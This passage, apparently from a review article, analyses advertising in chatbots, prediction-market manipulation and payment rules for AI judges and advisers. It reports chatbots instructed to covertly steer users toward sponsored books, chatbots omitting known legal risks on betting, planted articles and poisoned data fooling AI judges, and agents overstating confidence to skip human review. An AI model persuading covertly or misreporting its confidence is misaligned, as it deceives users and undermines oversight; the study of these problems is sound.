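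Separate software makes direct payment for an answer less likely, but outsiders still have to trust the company that the software is separate. An indirect incentive also remains, because a company that earns more when people discuss products has a reason to train its model to prolong those conversations, even if no advertiser pays for what the model says. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this.

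Maier and colleagues cite reports that the pilot reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. By August 31, OpenAI put the figure at $1 billion, with advertising in 89 countries. OpenAI has also loosened its rules on where advertisements may appear. It initially excluded conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company had changed the rules four times since March and had allowed some health and finance advertisements by August. These rule changes show that OpenAI revises its advertising rules within months, though they don't break its promise about answers.

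Competitors took different positions early in the year. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for advertisements in Gemini. His statement did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, where the company had already introduced advertisements in May 2025.

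### Whether readers notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether people can tell when a chatbot is promoting something. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

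| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Most participants noticed nothing, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

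Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and was similar for all five models. The subtle version of the instruction reduced influence by about 20 percentage points but also roughly halved the detection score, a tradeoff that an operator worried about its reputation might accept.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1 point, so the result doesn't show that labels are ineffective. The researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even a fall of 12 points would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive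 than the search page.

The chatbots' methods may explain why labels had so little effect. Customers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. A label on a sponsored book doesn't show how the model treated the others. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the link could partly reflect which customers they were talking to. Still, this explanation fits the success of the comparison table in Maier and colleagues' tests, since a table describes every option in the same terms.

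#### Effects on trust

The study's evidence on trust is indirect. Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, but no more confident that their book suited them. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. Persuasion changed which book people chose without making them value it less.

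The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people who kept their book barely changed among those who had used the search page. In all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, it fell by about 5 percentage points from around 35%, a drop of roughly one-seventh. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as those who had not, which suggests the labels hadn't prepared them for learning what the chatbot was doing.

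Nobody checked whether participants used a chatbot for their next purchase or believed one on other subjects, so the fall in the value they placed on one book does not show that they lost trust in chatbots. The stakes were also low, since participants spent none of their own money and the task took about 11 minutes. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered them towards an expensive loan might react more strongly.

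### Links to election betting

In an October 2026 audit, Prem and Kshirsagar of Princeton University looked at how live chatbots direct people to betting sites. They told five chatbots that they lived in Austin, Texas, wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, and needed to know the odds and where to place the bet. In 48 of 50 runs, the chatbot directed them to an election betting venue. The chatbots repeatedly mentioned Kalshi and Polymarket, although the question had named no platform.

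Texas law makes betting on elections a crime. Whether that law applies to federally regulated exchanges is in dispute, and courts have disagreed in related cases about sports contracts. All five chatbots mentioned the Texas ban when the researchers asked about it directly in a separate conversation. But fewer than half of the answers to the betting question mentioned the ban, and 37 of the 50 presented the platform as a lawful place to bet.

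The result does not by itself show paid influence, because the user asked where to bet and the two largest exchanges are the obvious answer. Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, and these commercial ties could affect what a chatbot suggests. But they can't explain the answers from ChatGPT and Claude, for which Prem and Kshirsagar name no such partnership. Each chatbot in the audit had ten runs, and only two runs in total failed to direct the user to a venue, so ChatGPT and Claude must have directed the user to one in at least 18 of their 20 runs.

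Stronger evidence would come from asking the same questions before and after a partnership began, or from checking whether a chatbot favoured its partner over an equally suitable exchange. The audit does show that a chatbot can have information about a legal risk and leave it out when a user is ready to spend money. An operator with a financial interest in the bet would benefit from that omission even without arranging it.

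### Telling a model that it has a stake

People who bet have a reason to be careful, and a model might behave differently if it is told in its prompt that it has money at risk. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small pilot. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models predicted which of the six had answered each question correctly. In one version the three models only made predictions, while in the other they started with a million units of a fictional currency and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction.

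The models were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .089): if betting had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Each version had only nine runs, three from each model. Repeated runs of one model tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the p-value suggests.

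Apart from the bets, the prompts also differed in the role they assigned the model, which was a careful forecaster in one and an expert gambler in the other. A change in accuracy could come from the role, from the running score the betting models received after each round, or from the imaginary money.

In the first of four rounds, before any feedback, the betting models' predictions were less accurate than the others' (75.3% correct against 79.4%). By the last round they were more accurate (87.2% against 82.3%). The betting models may mostly have learned which of the six models they were predicting were weak. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the strong four and failure for the weak two would have been right about 86% of the time, better than the overall result of either version.

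The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 units were correct in 168 of 170 cases, compared with 74% of those backed by 1,000 or less. A platform could therefore use bet size to help decide which AI rulings to send to a person, much as Kota's panel used stated confidence. However, Todasco tested only questions with clear right answers.

The pilot provides little evidence about whether a model with a stake in an outcome would manipulate it. The betting models earned fictional currency for correct predictions, but the other models had already answered, so the betting models could not change the results they were betting on.

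## The theory of a neutral judge when traders can act on the outcome

Human traders, unlike the models in Todasco's pilot, can sometimes change the result they bet on. Economists' theory of how this affects a market helps explain why some researchers want an AI judge to settle contracts, and how much protection such a judge could offer.

### Traders who can change the event

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, present what they believe is the first formal analysis of the problem. In their model, employees bet on whether their company will finish a project on time, and each can also put personal effort into helping or hindering the project. Employees work toward the outcome they bet on, so much of their effort cancels out and is wasted.

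The rest usually tilts the result. In the model, effort multiplies the odds, which changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 10% chance only to about 14%. The trader whose own estimate is closer to 50% therefore gains more from trying. With two traders who dislike risk equally, the optimist tries harder when the price is below 50 cents, and the pessimist does when it is above. On balance, their efforts move the event's chance towards 50% but not past it.

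Chakraborty and Das (2016), in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study people who bet on a vote in which they also take part. Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of a product. Alice trades first. Bob then either trades or stays out, with a probability that Alice knows. Both then vote 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average of their votes in dollars, so it pays nothing, 50 cents or $1. Bob votes honestly if he has stayed out. Anyone who has traded casts whichever vote earns more money.

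Alice and Bob trade with an automated dealer that starts the price at 50 cents and pays traders for moving it closer to the final result. If Bob is likely to trade, the two collude without talking. Under the most common payment formula, Alice moves the price to 20 cents, signaling that she will vote 0. Bob then moves it to zero and also votes 0. Alice takes about 68% of their joint profit and Bob takes 32%. She stops at 20 cents because at any lower price Bob would earn more by moving the price back up to 50 cents and voting 1, which would make the contract pay 50 cents. They can also collude in the other direction, with Alice moving the price to 80 cents and both voting 1.

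If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice moves the price to her real estimate of the average vote. Other people can then usually work out her private opinion from the price, even if she votes against that opinion. When Alice considers Bob's honest vote close to a toss-up (52% to 48%), collusion pays unless the chance that he stays out is above 83%. When she is 82% sure of his honest vote, the threshold is 96%.

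Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives to manipulate where each voter has little influence. Their model is therefore a poor match for Arena's text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes. It better fits a UMA dispute in which a few wallets hold most of the voting power. Chakraborty and Das mention Augur, a platform similar to UMA, where the people who report outcomes can also bet on them.

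### Traders who gain from the price itself

A trader may also want a high price because somebody will base a decision on it. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, first presented in 2011) gives the example of a vaccine maker that bets on a bad flu season so that a health agency will order more vaccine. An AI company could similarly buy contracts on its own model to impress customers.

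In their model, Alice has private news and benefits from a high final price. She trades first, and Bob, who has news of his own and no outside interest, trades last. The automated dealer rewards accuracy, so exaggeration costs Alice money. If her news justifies a price of f and she moves the price to r instead, her expected loss is

b × [f ln(f/r) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − r))]

where b sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is $1,000, good news justifies 60 cents, bad news justifies 30 cents, and convincing Bob that the news is good is worth $300 to Alice.

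| Price after Alice's trade | Expected loss if her news is bad | Expected loss if her news is good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $184 | $0 |
| 68 cents | $302 | $14 |

Bob can't trust a price of 60 cents, because Alice would pay $184 to reach it even with bad news if doing so gained her $300. He can trust 68 cents, because reaching it with bad news would cost her more than she could gain. When Alice has good news, she pays about $14 to prove it, and Bob then corrects the price. Chen and colleagues compare this to job applicants who get an expensive qualification mainly to show their ability. The final price still reflects all the information in this case, but the model also allows outcomes in which Alice makes the same trade whatever her news, so Bob learns nothing from it.

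The proof works only if Bob knows that Alice has an outside interest. Without one, Alice would move the price to exactly 60 cents on good news. If Bob can't tell whether she has an interest, an Alice with an interest and bad news could imitate that move for $184. Chen and colleagues show that the market must lose information when the outside gain is large enough to make this imitation worthwhile. Traders on an exchange with anonymous accounts usually face this kind of uncertainty.

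*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) gives another reason to expect manipulation to have lasting effects. In its model, traders learn from the price, so an artificial rise can change their beliefs, and later trades undo only part of the rise. Markets should be harder to manipulate when they have many traders and when those traders have less to learn from the price.

### Whether prices stay calibrated

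Some defenders of prediction markets reply that prices remain calibrated even when traders manipulate outcomes. Prices are calibrated if events priced at 60 cents happen 60% of the time. If those events happened 80% of the time, anyone could profit by buying every 60-cent contract, even without knowing who manipulates which event. This buying would raise the price.

The argument holds even if one trader fully controls the event at no cost. At a price of 20 cents, this trader buys "yes" and makes the event happen, for a profit of 80 cents per contract. At 80 cents, the trader buys "no" and prevents it. The two plans pay equally well only at 50 cents, so the price should settle near 50 cents and the event should happen about half the time. The market would then be perfectly calibrated, but its price would not help anyone predict whether the event will happen.

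Collusion has a similar result in Chakraborty and Das's model. If Bob trades, he knows both votes and moves the price to exactly what the contract will pay. The final price always matches the payout but contains little information about the product.

Calibration also requires traders to learn how often manipulation happens. They can do that with Bitcoin contracts that settle every five minutes, but can hardly do so with a monthly contract on the best AI model. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased if traders' wealth affects how much risk they accept. If it does not, they find that the price equals a properly weighted market belief.

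The Bitcoin contracts provide a partial test. Dai and colleagues looked at contracts that gave one side a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close. That side lost 1% of the time in normal rounds, but 34% of the time in rounds with unusually large last-moment Bitcoin orders against it.

This does not refute the calibration argument, because the researchers identified those rounds afterwards and traders could not have predicted them. If, for example, 3% of near-certain contracts faced such orders, about 2% would fail overall, so a price of 98 cents would be calibrated.

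Calibrated prices do not protect ordinary traders from losses. In an example from Dai and colleagues' model, an ordinary trader pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time, whether the trader bets on a rise or a fall. Bitcoin still rises in half of all rounds, so 50 cents is calibrated. The trader loses because Bitcoin dealers react to the bet. When they see someone buy the "up" contract, they suspect that a late Bitcoin purchase is an attempt to influence settlement, so they raise the price less in response. After an early fall, an ordinary late purchase then no longer brings the price back to the level at which the contract would have an even chance. A manipulator can make up for this by placing the late order, but an ordinary trader depends on someone else to place it.

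In their revised study, Dai and colleagues estimate that 821 wallets made $8.2 million over two months in rounds with signs of manipulation, and that retail traders lost $7.6 million in the same rounds. This is far more than the $1.28 million reported in earlier press coverage. The researchers selected the wallets by profit, so some owners may have been lucky, although the group as a whole only broke even in other rounds.

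People may also stop using a price they suspect has been manipulated. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, participants acting as managers underused market information when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market. A calibrated price can therefore lose much of its value to the people it was meant to inform if they distrust it.

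### Fixing the judge before trading opens

Andrew Hall's proposal, published by a16z crypto, would take settlement decisions away from people who can hold positions in the market. He wants a method that is hard to manipulate, reasonably accurate, known in advance and visibly impartial. Committees of insiders also struggle to be impartial in ordinary finance. Hall's example is credit default swaps, which pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have complained about secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

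The best argument for recording the model and prompt before trading opens is that it makes the judge predictable. Traders can then allow for its mistakes in the price. Suppose a judge rules "yes" on 85% of events that happened and on 5% of those that did not. If an event has a 70% chance, the fair price of a "yes" contract is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.61

or 61 cents. Traders who know the error rates lose nothing on average at this price. A reader who wants the event's true probability can also recover it:

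(0.61 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.70

This would not work with a token vote whose error rates depend on what the voters own, or with an AI judge whose error rates someone could change after trading began. Hall concedes that planted news stories could do this, though he thinks planting them in major outlets would be expensive. He also mentions the risk of poisoned training data, and warns that contracts with different models and prompts would split traders among many small markets.

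He recommends varied sources, a few standard combinations of model and prompt, and trials on low-stakes contracts. He also wants to let people decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer, which conflicts with his promise that nobody will use discretion after trading opens. If people can overrule the judge, traders have someone to influence again, and if they can't, the contract pays out on an obvious error. If the contract included an appeal rule from the start, traders would at least know who can overrule the judge and how.

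### How high to set the bar for an appeal

Gensyn proposes such a rule and works out how strict it should be. The company has a commercial interest in the answer because it launched Delphi, a market that AI models settle, in April 2026. Its investors include a16z, the investment firm behind the site that published Hall's proposal, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*.

In Gensyn's design, an AI judge rules first and is wrong with probability ε. Token holders can overturn the ruling in a dispute vote, but only if at least a share α of the votes favours doing so. Gensyn assumes that an attacker controls some of the votes and that everyone else votes for the truth.

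- If the judge is right, which has probability 1 − ε, the attacker must overturn the ruling and needs at least α of the votes.
- If the judge is wrong, which has probability ε, the attacker only has to stop honest voters from reaching α, and needs just over 1 − α of the votes.

An attack is easier when it needs fewer votes. Gensyn therefore measures its ease as 1 minus the required share, which gives 1 − α when the judge is right and α when the judge is wrong. Multiplying each by its probability and taking the larger result gives

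vulnerability = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

This number is useful for comparing designs, but it is not the probability that an attack will succeed.

Without credible neutrality, people with money at stake can influence the first ruling, so the designer has to prepare for any error rate ε from 0 to 1. The first term is largest when ε is 0, where it equals 1 − α, and the second is largest when ε is 1, where it equals α. The larger of α and 1 − α is always at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when α is 1/2. By this measure, UMA's simple majority is already the best threshold when traders can influence the first ruling.

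With credible neutrality, ε stays fixed whatever positions traders hold. Raising α makes the first term smaller and the second larger, so the best threshold is where they are equal:

(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα, which gives α = 1 − ε

Vulnerability is then ε(1 − ε).

| | Judge wrong 5% of the time | Judge wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold with neutrality | 95% | 85% |
| Vulnerability with neutrality | 4.75% | 12.75% |
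| Lowest vulnerability without neutrality | 50% | 50% |
| Votes needed to overturn a correct ruling | 95% | 85% |
| Votes needed to protect a wrong ruling | just over 5% | just over 15% |

A neutral judge helps only if the platform also raises the threshold above a simple majority. With a simple majority, vulnerability is still 47.5% when the judge is wrong 5% of the time.

### A small group can protect a mistake

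A serious drawback of the 95% threshold is that anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can prevent a correction when the judge is wrong. Under a simple majority, they would need more than half. The formula allows this because it is based on the assumption that such mistakes are rare. But an attacker can wait for one, because whoever holds contracts on the losing side sees the ruling before deciding whether to spend money on votes.

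The effect depends on how many votes the attacker has. The next table, derived from Gensyn's assumptions, shows the share of yes-or-no contracts on which an attacker could cause a wrong settlement.

| Attacker's share of votes | Simple majority | 95% threshold, judge wrong 5% of the time | 85% threshold, judge wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
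| 60% | 100% | 5% | 15% |

A higher threshold gives much better protection against a group with 60% of the votes but worse protection against a holder with 25%. Both are concerns for UMA, because a few wallets hold so much of its voting power. A platform could reduce the problem by letting a large minority send a doubtful ruling to an independent panel, although traders would then have a reason to influence the panel.

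#### When errors favour one answer

Some contracts have more than two possible answers, and an attacker may want one particular wrong answer. Gensyn defines ε* as the highest probability that the judge gives a wrong answer from which a single attacker could profit. The formula becomes

vulnerability = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), ε*α}

and its lowest value is ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*), at a threshold of (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*).

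Suppose a judge must name the best of six AI companies and is wrong 15% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the five wrong answers, it gives each one 3% of the time, so ε* is 3%. The best threshold is 96.6%, and vulnerability falls to 2.9%. If all the errors fall on one company, ε* is 15% and vulnerability returns to 12.75%. This refinement doesn't help with a yes-or-no contract, which has only one wrong answer.

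Gensyn warns that language models rarely spread their errors evenly. They may favour whichever side sounds more confident, or be less reliable in some languages or subjects. A trader who discovers such a pattern can buy the favoured answer in advance. The lower figure also applies only to an attacker who commits to an answer beforehand. On a busy market, somebody probably already owns contracts on whichever wrong answer the judge gives, and so has a reason to defend it. In that case ε* equals ε, even if the errors are evenly spread.

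### Honest voters and known error rates

The derivation assumes that everyone except the attacker votes for the truth. But with a 95% threshold, a wrong ruling stands even without an attacker if 8% of honest voters misread the rules. This could easily happen in a dispute over the meaning of "suit".

Voters may also have reasons to support a ruling they believe is wrong. If a platform kept UMA's penalty for voting with the losing side and raised the threshold for overturning a ruling to 95%, voters who doubted that a correction could reach 95% would do better to side with the judge. Some of the voters assumed to be honest may have bets of their own, as some UMA voters have had.

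The platform also has to know the judge's error rate, which varies by subject. With the accuracy figures Kota cites for Chainlink's system, Gensyn's formula would set the threshold at 99.7% for sports and about 85% for politics and cryptocurrency. At 99.7%, someone with slightly more than 0.3% of the votes could stop a wrong ruling on a match from being overturned.

A somewhat wrong estimate of the judge's error rate increases vulnerability only a little by Gensyn's measure. If a platform sets a 95% threshold for a judge that actually errs 15% of the time, vulnerability is 14.25%, compared with 12.75% at the right threshold. Biased selection of cases is more troubling, because the average error rate includes many easy questions while attackers look for hard ones. Wen and colleagues found that language models could predict only to a limited extent, from a contract's rules, whether the contract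 would end in a dispute. A platform therefore can't rely on a model to identify the hard contracts before trading opens so that they can be given a different threshold.

Gensyn suggests letting the judge estimate its own chance of error for each ruling. If the judge put that chance at 10%, the vote threshold for correcting the ruling would be 90%. This works only if the estimates are calibrated and nobody with a position can influence them. An attacker who made the judge wrong and confident would raise the threshold and so need fewer votes to block a correction.

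### A frozen model can still read editable evidence

Evidence tampering is the hardest problem for the theory. Gensyn calls a ruling credibly neutral if it does not depend on who holds which position, given the true outcome and the state of the world. The state of the world includes the news and all other evidence, so a judge can meet this definition and still rule for whoever planted the evidence.

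Suppose a trader bets that two governments have reached an agreement, then publishes three false reports that they have. The judge's model and prompt are unchanged, and the judge would give the same answer to those reports whoever owned the contracts. But the trader published the reports only because of the bet. The money at stake therefore affects the ruling through the evidence, so the ruling is not neutral in the ordinary sense that matters to the person who loses.

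Recording the model, the prompt and the list of sources does not prevent this. A contract about a future event needs evidence that does not exist when trading opens, so nobody can freeze the contents of those sources in advance. In the Paris temperature case, even a perfectly neutral judge that relied on the airport sensor would have reported the same strange readings. Gensyn considers robust evidence a separate requirement and leaves a full treatment of it to later work.

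The same algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge's error rate is e₀ when nobody interferes and an attacker can raise it to e₁ with false evidence. The designer now has to prepare for every rate in between. The best threshold is (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ + e₁), and vulnerability at that threshold is

e₁(1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ + e₁)

If e₀ is 5% and false evidence can raise the rate to 40%, the best threshold falls from 95% to about 70%, and vulnerability rises from 4.75% to about 28%. A platform that kept the 95% threshold would have a vulnerability of 38%. If attackers could make the judge wrong every time, the lowest possible vulnerability would be about 49%, almost as high as with no neutrality.

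These error rates are illustrations, but in experiments, planted articles and fake sources have changed some models' answers by large amounts. A platform that wants a high threshold therefore has to measure the judge's error rate while people are trying to deceive it. An error rate from a test without attackers would make the threshold too high.

### Limits on the influence of one source

Using many sources seems a natural remedy for manipulation. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, claims that there is a mathematical limit to what an attacker can achieve by tampering with one source. It proposes contracts whose value follows a language model's running estimate of an event's probability, so that traders can't profit by pushing a market price. It cites an attacker who spent about $7 million in September 2024 in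 a failed attempt to push down the price of a Polymarket election contract and win $1.5 million on a linked one.

The post assumes that the model's estimate P is a weighted average of the probabilities that independent sources suggest:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If an attacker changes source i's probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′, the estimate changes by wᵢ × |pᵢ − pᵢ′|. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the change can't exceed wᵢ. The weights add up to 1, so if all n sources have equal weight, the limit is 1/n. With 20 equally weighted sources, one false report could move the estimate by at most 5 percentage points.

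The proof is correct for a weighted average, but even then its guarantee is weaker for a verdict than for an estimate. If a judge rules "yes" whenever the estimate is above 50%, and 20 sources average 48%, changing one source could raise the average to 53% and reverse the ruling. An attacker can also add sources. Adding three false reports to ten real ones could move an equal-weight average by up to 3/13, or about 23 percentage points.

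A language model does not necessarily average its sources. It may follow one official-looking document and ignore nine others, or treat three reports that cite one another as independent confirmation. The post acknowledges that a model might combine sources differently and that sources might not be independent. Twenty newspapers that repeat the same agency report are effectively one source, so an attacker who deceived the agency would control all twenty reports.

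In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five false articles raised the Tether forecast from 15% to 95%, which shows how far a real system can depart from equal weights. If the system had been averaging its sources, and the real articles still pointed to 15%, the false ones would have needed about 94% of the total weight. Either the system gave the other sources very little weight, or it was not averaging.

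The post also gives a limit that does not depend on weighted averages. It requires many pieces of evidence that are independent of one another once the true outcome is known, and an attacker who can't see the other pieces when tampering with one. These conditions might hold for private reports that arrive at the same moment, but they fit public news poorly because the attacker can read it before writing a false story to match.

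One reply to the post objects that if the judge reads only trusted sources, a contract could use those sources directly. This objection is strong for a football score or an official statistic, where a language model adds another possible source of error. It is weaker when someone has to compare long news reports with the contract's wording.

A platform could enforce equal weights by having the model assess each source separately and averaging the results with ordinary software. The 1/n limit would then hold for any single source, provided the sources were independent. Lu and Zhang tried a related method, taking the median of separate forecasts, which largely withstood one false article but not five.

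The averaging rule that Polymarket adopted for its Bitcoin contracts works better than a rule that relies on web pages, because a trader can publish more pages to outweigh the real ones but can't lengthen the fixed minute over which software averages prices. Dai and colleagues found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute.

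## The theory of paying advisers and AI providers

Paid advisers and companies that sell access to language models both supply the text that determines how much they are paid. An adviser's own report is usually part of what a client or an AI judge reads when deciding what the advice was worth, so the adviser, unlike a trader who plants false reports, doesn't have to find a way to get it in front of the judge. A language model company produces both the answer and the word count on the bill. Economists look for payment rules that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by reporting truthfully, and several recent papers examine when such rules stop working for AI.

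### Paying for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster the most, on average, for reporting the probability they really believe. The standard example is the Brier score from 1950, which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives as minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. As a payment of up to $100, it becomes

pay = 100 × (1 − (r − y)²)

where r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that a software project has a 70% chance of finishing on time.

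| Report | Pay if on time | Pay if late | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 70% | $91 | $51 | $79 |
| 90% | $99 | $19 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $70 |

An honest report earns the most on average. A report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d earns 100d² less, so the forecaster loses little from a small lie and much more from a large one. The formula requires a probability and an observable outcome, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that simply asserts something, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out.

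The guarantee also assumes that the forecast affects nothing except the pay. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows what happens if the forecast can influence the recorded outcome. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, so an honest report earns $75. If the evaluator reads a forecast of 70% and is persuaded by it, the chance of a recorded success might rise to 70%. The forecaster then earns $79 on average, and the forecast is accurate only because the evaluator believed it.

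Forecasts that guide a decision cause another problem, because usually only the chosen option has an outcome to score. Suppose a client will fund whichever of two projects the adviser rates higher. Project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has 5%. If the adviser reports this honestly, the client funds A and the adviser earns $76 on average. If the adviser claims that A has no chance but reports B's chance honestly, the client funds B and the adviser earns $95.25 on average, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

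Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that ordinary scoring rules can't avoid this problem if the client always picks the option with the best forecast. Later work found that a client can restore honesty by choosing at random, with some chance of picking each option, but the client must then sometimes fund project B.

### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking two or more forecasters and paying them based on their relative performance. With two forecasters, each receives their own score minus the other's, so the payments add up to zero.

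In the example, if the rival reports honestly on both projects, the adviser now gains nothing by lying to steer the client and may lose money. If the lie gets B funded, the adviser and the rival have both forecast B at 5%, so they score the same and the adviser earns nothing, just as it would have by being honest. If the client funds A despite the lie, the adviser scores $40 on average and the rival $76, so the adviser loses $36 on average.

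Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the forecasters' incentive to influence which option the client picks, and that no other way of scoring them together does. In a toy experiment, models trained under these payments did not learn to steer the choice, even in an environment that encouraged steering.

Two equally good forecasters earn nothing from the scores, so the client has to pay them a separate fee to take part. Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the payments always add up to zero and two forecasters who tell the same lie lose nothing between them. Two traders with positions on the same side, or one company that secretly controls both forecasters, could push the client towards a decision they profit from, without losing any money on the scores.

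### When a report wins approval

An AI system's report can also determine whether the system may act without human review. For example, a company that supplies an AI judge might earn more from rulings that skip human review, which would give it a reason to overstate the judge's confidence.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that is paid for accuracy and also benefits from approval. The abstract of the May version concluded that "smooth scoring-based oversight cannot elicit truthful reports from a strategic agent" and recommended sharp thresholds. The revised version concludes instead that a gradual approval rule can select the right agents if it is steep enough, and that a sharp threshold doesn't make all agents honest either.

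Suppose an agent receives the $100 Brier payment, and approval is worth another $9 to it. The client wants to approve only agents with at least a 40% chance of success. If the client approves every report of 40% or more, an agent with a 20% chance can claim 40%, which costs it $4 on average, and gain the $9 from approval. Every agent with a chance above 10% will be approved.

The client can correct for this by demanding a report of 70%. Claiming 70% costs an agent with a 40% chance exactly $9, which is what approval is worth. The claim would cost weaker agents more than that, so only stronger agents seek approval, and the client approves the right ones. However, every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% now reports 70%. This is harmless if the client needs only a yes or no, but it would mislead anyone who used the reports as forecasts.

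A gradual rule can work just as well. In this example, the client could raise the chance of approval steadily from zero at a report of 55% to certainty at 70%. If the slope is any gentler, either some agents below 40% get approval or some above it don't. A slope that is only slightly too gentle causes very little loss.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The client controls only the approval rule.** If the client could also charge $9 for approval, agents would report honestly.
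- **The client knows what approval is worth to the agent.** If it were worth $16 instead of $9, agents with a 30% chance would also pass the 70% bar.
- **Approval is not worth too much.** An agent with a 40% chance can claim 100% at an average cost of $36, so no bar works if approval is worth more than that.
- **The client can't tell an exaggeration from real confidence.** A long enough record would reveal it, but detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many observations.
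- **Every report eventually gets a score.** This includes reports from agents that the client turned down, so someone has to find out what would have happened.

The assumption about the value of approval is hard to meet when traders can hold anonymous positions, because the client can't know how much a favourable decision is worth to the agent's owner. Reputation may discourage exaggeration if the same agent returns many times. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns money whenever a user delegates a task to it, and must weigh that income against its future reputation. The user learns how well the agent performs only by delegating, so an agent that nobody trusts cannot prove itself.

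### Keeping a report away from its own score

Della Penna's July 2026 preprint proposes a general rule called settlement factorization. Advice may influence the client's decision, but an adviser's report must not influence the label that scores it. The label is the verdict or measurement that determines the adviser's pay, such as "delivered on time". This rule differs from Gensyn's credible neutrality, which concerns whether a ruling depends on who holds which position.

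In Della Penna's example, a company wants to move a computer system and invites providers to submit plans. It keeps four separate records:

1. The evidence from each report, in a standard form that lists claims, sources and forecasts but leaves out persuasive language.
2. The decision, which may draw on every provider's evidence.
3. A label for each provider, which comes from hidden tests, system logs, later audits or other providers' reports, but not from the provider's own report.
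4. A written explanation, which the company generates from the decision and its evidence and which can't change any payment.

A persuasive report could influence both the choice of provider and the score if, for simplicity, a language model reads the reports, chooses a provider, judges the result and sets the payment in a single prompt. Using separate prompts for the decision and the evaluation doesn't help if the evaluator still reads the report or a summary based on it.

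#### The condition for honest advice

Della Penna's condition uses four quantities:

- **Truthful margin (γ)** is the least by which an honest report's expected pay exceeds a dishonest one's when the label is clean.
- **Outside interest (D)** is the most an adviser can gain, apart from this pay, by steering the decision. Examples are winning a contract or a bet.
- **Label sensitivity (L)** is how much the pay can vary with the label. If the pay ranges from $0 to $100, L is 100.
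- **Own-report leakage (ε)** is the largest amount by which the real evaluator's probability of any verdict can differ from a clean evaluator's. If a clean evaluator would record a success 50% of the time and the real one does so 53% of the time, ε is 0.03.

Honest advice is sure to pay best if

γ > D + 2Lε

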